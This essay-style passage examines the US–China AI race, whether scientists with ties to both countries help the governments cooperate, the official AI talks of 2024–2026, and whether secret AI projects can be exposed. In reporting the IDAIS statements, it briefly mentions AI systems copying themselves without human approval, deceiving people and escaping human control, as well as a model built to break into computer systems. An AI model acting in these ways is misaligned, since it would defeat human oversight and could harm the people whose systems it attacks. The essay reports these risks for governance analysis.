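Counting researchers can't settle the third premise, but RogerDearnaley offers a way to think about it. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if your side builds it quickly, and only 60% if a rival does. Stopping for good and leaving it to the rival would then make a good outcome less likely. He was writing about Anthropic and other companies, but the reasoning works equally well for countries.

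Slowing down is a different choice from stopping, because the slower side may stay ahead. Say that a careful American effort would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%, and let *q* be the probability that slowing down hands China the lead. Slowing down is worth it if

*0.9(1 − q) + 0.6q > 0.8*

which holds when *q* is below one third. The experts in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) would dispute the 60%. They argue that the winner of a race can't escape AI's safety risks, so it matters less who comes first. If the chance of a good outcome under a Chinese lead were 75%, the United States could accept a two-in-three risk of losing its lead and still be better off slowing down. Someone who put it at 30% would slow down only if the risk were below one in six.

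## Whether diaspora ties help governments cooperate

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, so many people who want a slowdown hope that the United States and China will agree on one. Some of them expect researchers with ties to both countries to help. Their argument goes like this:

1. People who trained together trust each other and judge technical evidence in similar ways.
2. They pass their judgments on to officials at home.
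3. Officials on both sides then start from the same facts, which makes agreement easier.

An article on the website China-US Focus argues that unofficial talks among scientists and companies can push official talks to go further.

In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas described how this might work. He defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a subject that matters to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and some idea of what governments should do. Haas thought these networks had the most influence when officials were uncertain and turned to experts to find out what was in their country's interest.

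A diaspora doesn't automatically meet this definition, because people can share a university without agreeing about much. Yann LeCun worked under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s and later shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio fear that people could lose control of AI, and LeCun thinks they are badly wrong.

### Pugwash and nuclear arms control

The usual precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists attended the first conference, held in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

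The test ban is weaker evidence than it seems. In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December, and this quick path from scientists to heads of government is what the hopeful argument predicts. But the two governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed didn't cover underground tests, so it didn't need the stations.

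The case that scientists influenced the missile treaty is stronger. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues at Pugwash that defenses against missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defenses. The Soviet premier rejected this argument in 1967, but his government signed a treaty limiting such defenses in 1972. Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives the scientists part of the credit. The cost of the defenses and the progress of the American program gave Soviet leaders other reasons to sign.

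Neither case provides much evidence about diasporas. Few Soviet scientists of that generation had worked in the United States. Emanuel Adler, writing in the same journal issue as Haas, traced the main ideas of arms control to a group of American scientists and strategists who convinced their own government first and the Soviet Union later. So Pugwash suggests that scientists from rival countries can help their governments agree even if they did not train together.

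Weather forecasting is a small example of how personal ties can help governments cooperate. Yang notes that three senior figures in the founding of a joint European forecasting center had started their careers about 25 years earlier on Carl-Gustaf Rossby's project in Stockholm, and only one of them was Swedish. But the countries that set up the center were already on good terms.

Tsung-Dao Lee, a Chinese-born Nobel laureate at Columbia University, is a closer precedent. From 1979 he ran a program that brought about 900 Chinese physics students to American doctoral programs. The two countries established diplomatic relations that same year, largely because both feared the Soviet Union. Lee made good use of an opportunity that the governments had created for their own reasons.

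### The émigrés who helped start a race

Ties between scientists can also speed up a race. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had studied and taught in Berlin before he fled the Nazis. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. It warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb and mentioned the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Weizsäcker, the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry, worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments.

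The next spring, two other émigrés in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memo calculating that a bomb would need far less uranium than physicists had thought. They had no evidence that Germany was building one, but they pointed out that German scientists could read the same published data. Peierls had studied under Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist still in Germany, and knew how good he was. A British committee followed up the memo, and its 1941 report helped persuade Washington to commit to building a bomb.

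The émigrés knew how capable their former colleagues were but misjudged what they were working on. By 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, but the Allies didn't learn how little Germany had achieved until late 1944. Face-to-face contact didn't help either. When Heisenberg visited his old mentor Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, Bohr came away believing that Germany was working on a bomb.

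Some of the same people later tried to slow the arms race down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, quit the bomb project once he knew that Germany had no bomb, and he later helped found the Pugwash conferences. Szilard attended the first one.

A Chinese-born researcher in San Francisco could be in a similar position today. If she tells American officials that her former classmates in Hangzhou are brilliant, they might see that as a reason to negotiate or to tighten chip controls. *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for organizers of unofficial talks from the think tank IAPS, warns that such meetings can have harmful results. For example, warning officials how dangerous AI could become could plausibly make it more appealing to them by showing how powerful it could be.

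### Unofficial talks about AI

The best-known effort of this kind in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which had held five meetings by 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* names Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as the founders of IDAIS.

Both Chinese founders have had careers in the United States. Yao earned doctorates at Harvard and Illinois and taught at Stanford and Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang earned his doctorate in Washington and once ran Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, where other researchers later designed ResNet. Neither Western founder had a comparable career in China. Russell is an Englishman at Berkeley. Bengio works in Canada, as does Hinton, who joined later meetings. Gallo and colleagues thought Canada was one of the countries that might connect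 the American and Chinese research communities.

The scientists have signed a series of joint statements:

- At the first meeting, near Oxford in 2023, they called for "coordinated global action" on AI safety research and governance, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. CHAI is Russell's research center.
- In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.
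- In Shanghai in July 2025 they addressed AI systems that deceive people, as IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports.
- In London in 2026 they warned about losing control of increasingly autonomous systems.

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, they also presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organizers' account, and the officials may just have been polite to distinguished visitors.

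Yao also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in international discussions of AI safety and advises its government. The Carnegie Endowment names Fu Ying, a former diplomat, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, as the other key figures. Xue earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and taught in Washington before returning to China. Two of the three, Yao and Xue, have worked in both China and the United States. This is the clearest sign so far that people with such careers have a visible role.

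It is much harder to show that their American years made a difference. Ambitious Chinese scientists of their generation usually went abroad, so almost any committee of them would include returnees. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Yao, Xue and a third CnAISDA leader, Zeng Yi, have warned that AI could be deadly, though Zeng took his degrees in Beijing. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, has warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to the newsletter *Special Edition*. His doctorate is from Japan. All of these scientists could have reached their views by reading the same papers.

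The shared judgment may also not extend to the companies that build the models. IAPS knew of fewer warnings about catastrophic risk by the heads of Chinese AI companies than by the heads of American ones.

Other unofficial talks bring in more people with government experience. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, with Fu Ying as a leading participant. Another series, on the digital economy, held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), former officials and experts discussed chips, AI and ways for the two governments to communicate more. The delegates issued joint recommendations, but these aren't evidence of whether anyone's background in the other country made them easier to write.

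### Official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the scientists presented their red lines in Beijing. About nine people from each side met for seven hours, according to The Japan Times (2024). The talks went badly, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which drew on interviews with four people who attended. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits on a capability "as being a trap".

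There was no sign in May that the scientists had convinced anyone important in March. That is evidence against a quick effect, but ideas may take years to reach negotiators, as they seem to have done with missile defense.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) calls this their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. The Trump administration then showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. The *Los Angeles Times* attributes the change to alarm about Mythos in both capitals.

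The two governments have moved faster since then. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI. In September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for reporting serious incidents.

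Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no one has said publicly who would staff it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two presidents expect to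 meet again in Miami in mid-December.

No public evidence shows that a researcher with a career in both countries influenced any of these agreements. The people named in the news reports are nearly all politicians and officials. Scientists may have advised them in private, but shared fears are enough to explain the agreements. Both governments fear nuclear war, and both have computer systems that a model like Mythos could attack.

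Haas's theory still partly fits, because officials faced something they didn't understand and listened to experts. In Washington, though, those experts included Anthropic, an American company that had warned the administration about its own model. Officials didn't need a diaspora to hear from it. This looks more like Adler's account of arms control, in which experts convince their own government first.

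### What rivals can safely share

Even friendly officials need topics on which cooperation won't help the other side too much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers four ways joint safety research could backfire. The research could make AI in general more capable, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

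They find that verification and shared protocols are especially suitable for cooperation. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, ideally without seeing the system itself. Shared protocols are agreed procedures for handling AI safely. Tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons are riskier, because good test questions contain sensitive knowledge about those weapons.

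The incident channel is a protocol in this sense, so it is a sensible place to start. The rest of the official agenda needs more care. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment also recommends starting with tests for extreme risks, since testing is immature in both countries. It suggests that the two countries compare ways to organize *red teams*, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They could do so without exchanging the most dangerous questions or their models' answers.

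A common objection to sharing safety research is that it also makes AI more capable. The best example is training models on human judgments of their answers, which researchers developed partly to make AI do what people want and which then helped turn language models into useful products such as ChatGPT. The objection is strong for research on controlling models, because a company can sell a model that follows instructions well. It is much weaker for an agreed form for reporting accidents. Even a method that improves a Chinese model may be worth sharing if it stops that model from attacking American hospitals.

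### Can a secret project hide its staff?

Some Americans suspect that China isn't really focused on applications and wonder whether it has an AGI program "hidden in the mountains somewhere", as Matt Sheehan put it to the *Los Angeles Times*. An agreement to slow down AI development would need some way to rule out such a program. Satellite images can reveal a large data center but not what its computers are doing. The movement of researchers might offer another clue.

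Peierls tried something similar during the war. He looked through the lists of physics lectures at German universities and found most physicists teaching their usual courses in their usual places, which correctly suggested that Germany had no enormous bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the physicists there were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build one too. Exposing a secret project can evidently speed up a race as well as enforce an agreement.

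A simple formula shows why the freedom to move and talk could matter. Suppose *N* people know about a secret project and each has a chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. Then

*chance of exposure in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If each of 500 people has a 0.1% chance of revealing the project within a year, the chance that it comes to light in that time is 39%. If exit bans and tight security cut each person's chance to 0.01%, the project's chance of exposure falls to 5%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that employees act independently. Real employees don't, since a government can frighten all of them at once.

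Diaspora ties could raise *p*, because a professor in California might notice that a former classmate in Beijing has stopped publishing, attending conferences and answering messages. But researchers at leading American companies have also stopped publishing much of their work, so silence is a weaker clue than it was in 1942. Disputes like the one over NeurIPS weaken it further, because a researcher who misses the conference may just be boycotting it.

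A determined state can hide even a researcher with friends abroad, as China did during its nuclear program. Deng Jiaxian took a doctorate at Purdue University in Indiana, went home in 1950, and disappeared from public view in 1958 to work on the bomb. In 1971 his childhood friend Chen-Ning Yang, by then a Nobel laureate in the United States, visited China and asked him whether an American had helped to build it. Deng checked with his superiors before he answered that none had. Yang got accurate information through the friendship, but only after the Chinese government had approved it.

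### Mediators whom both governments suspect

Both governments are most likely to suspect the researchers who know both countries best, as their visa checks, investigations and exit bans show. The United States lost a possible go-between this way in Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. They kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile program.

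Suspicion may explain why the most visible intermediaries in AI are people like Yao, who gave up his American citizenship and has a secure position in China. The many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies know more about frontier models but have no comparable public role. Security officers are trained to worry about contacts such as a Google engineer meeting Chinese officials, even to discuss AI safety. Suspicion grew in November 2026, when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over what *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes as a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy.

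There will probably also be fewer people like Yao, because more of China's leading researchers now train and work entirely in China. A Chinese delegation in 2045 might include many excellent scientists but hardly any who have taught at Princeton.

Governments could protect intermediaries by appointing them, since a researcher whom both countries have invited to a meeting has less reason to fear an investigation for attending it. But the other side will then treat the researcher as a government representative and discount what they say. Appointed intermediaries can still be useful. Soviet scientists needed the state's permission to attend the Pugwash conferences, as their American colleagues knew, and they were valuable partly because they could report back to Moscow.
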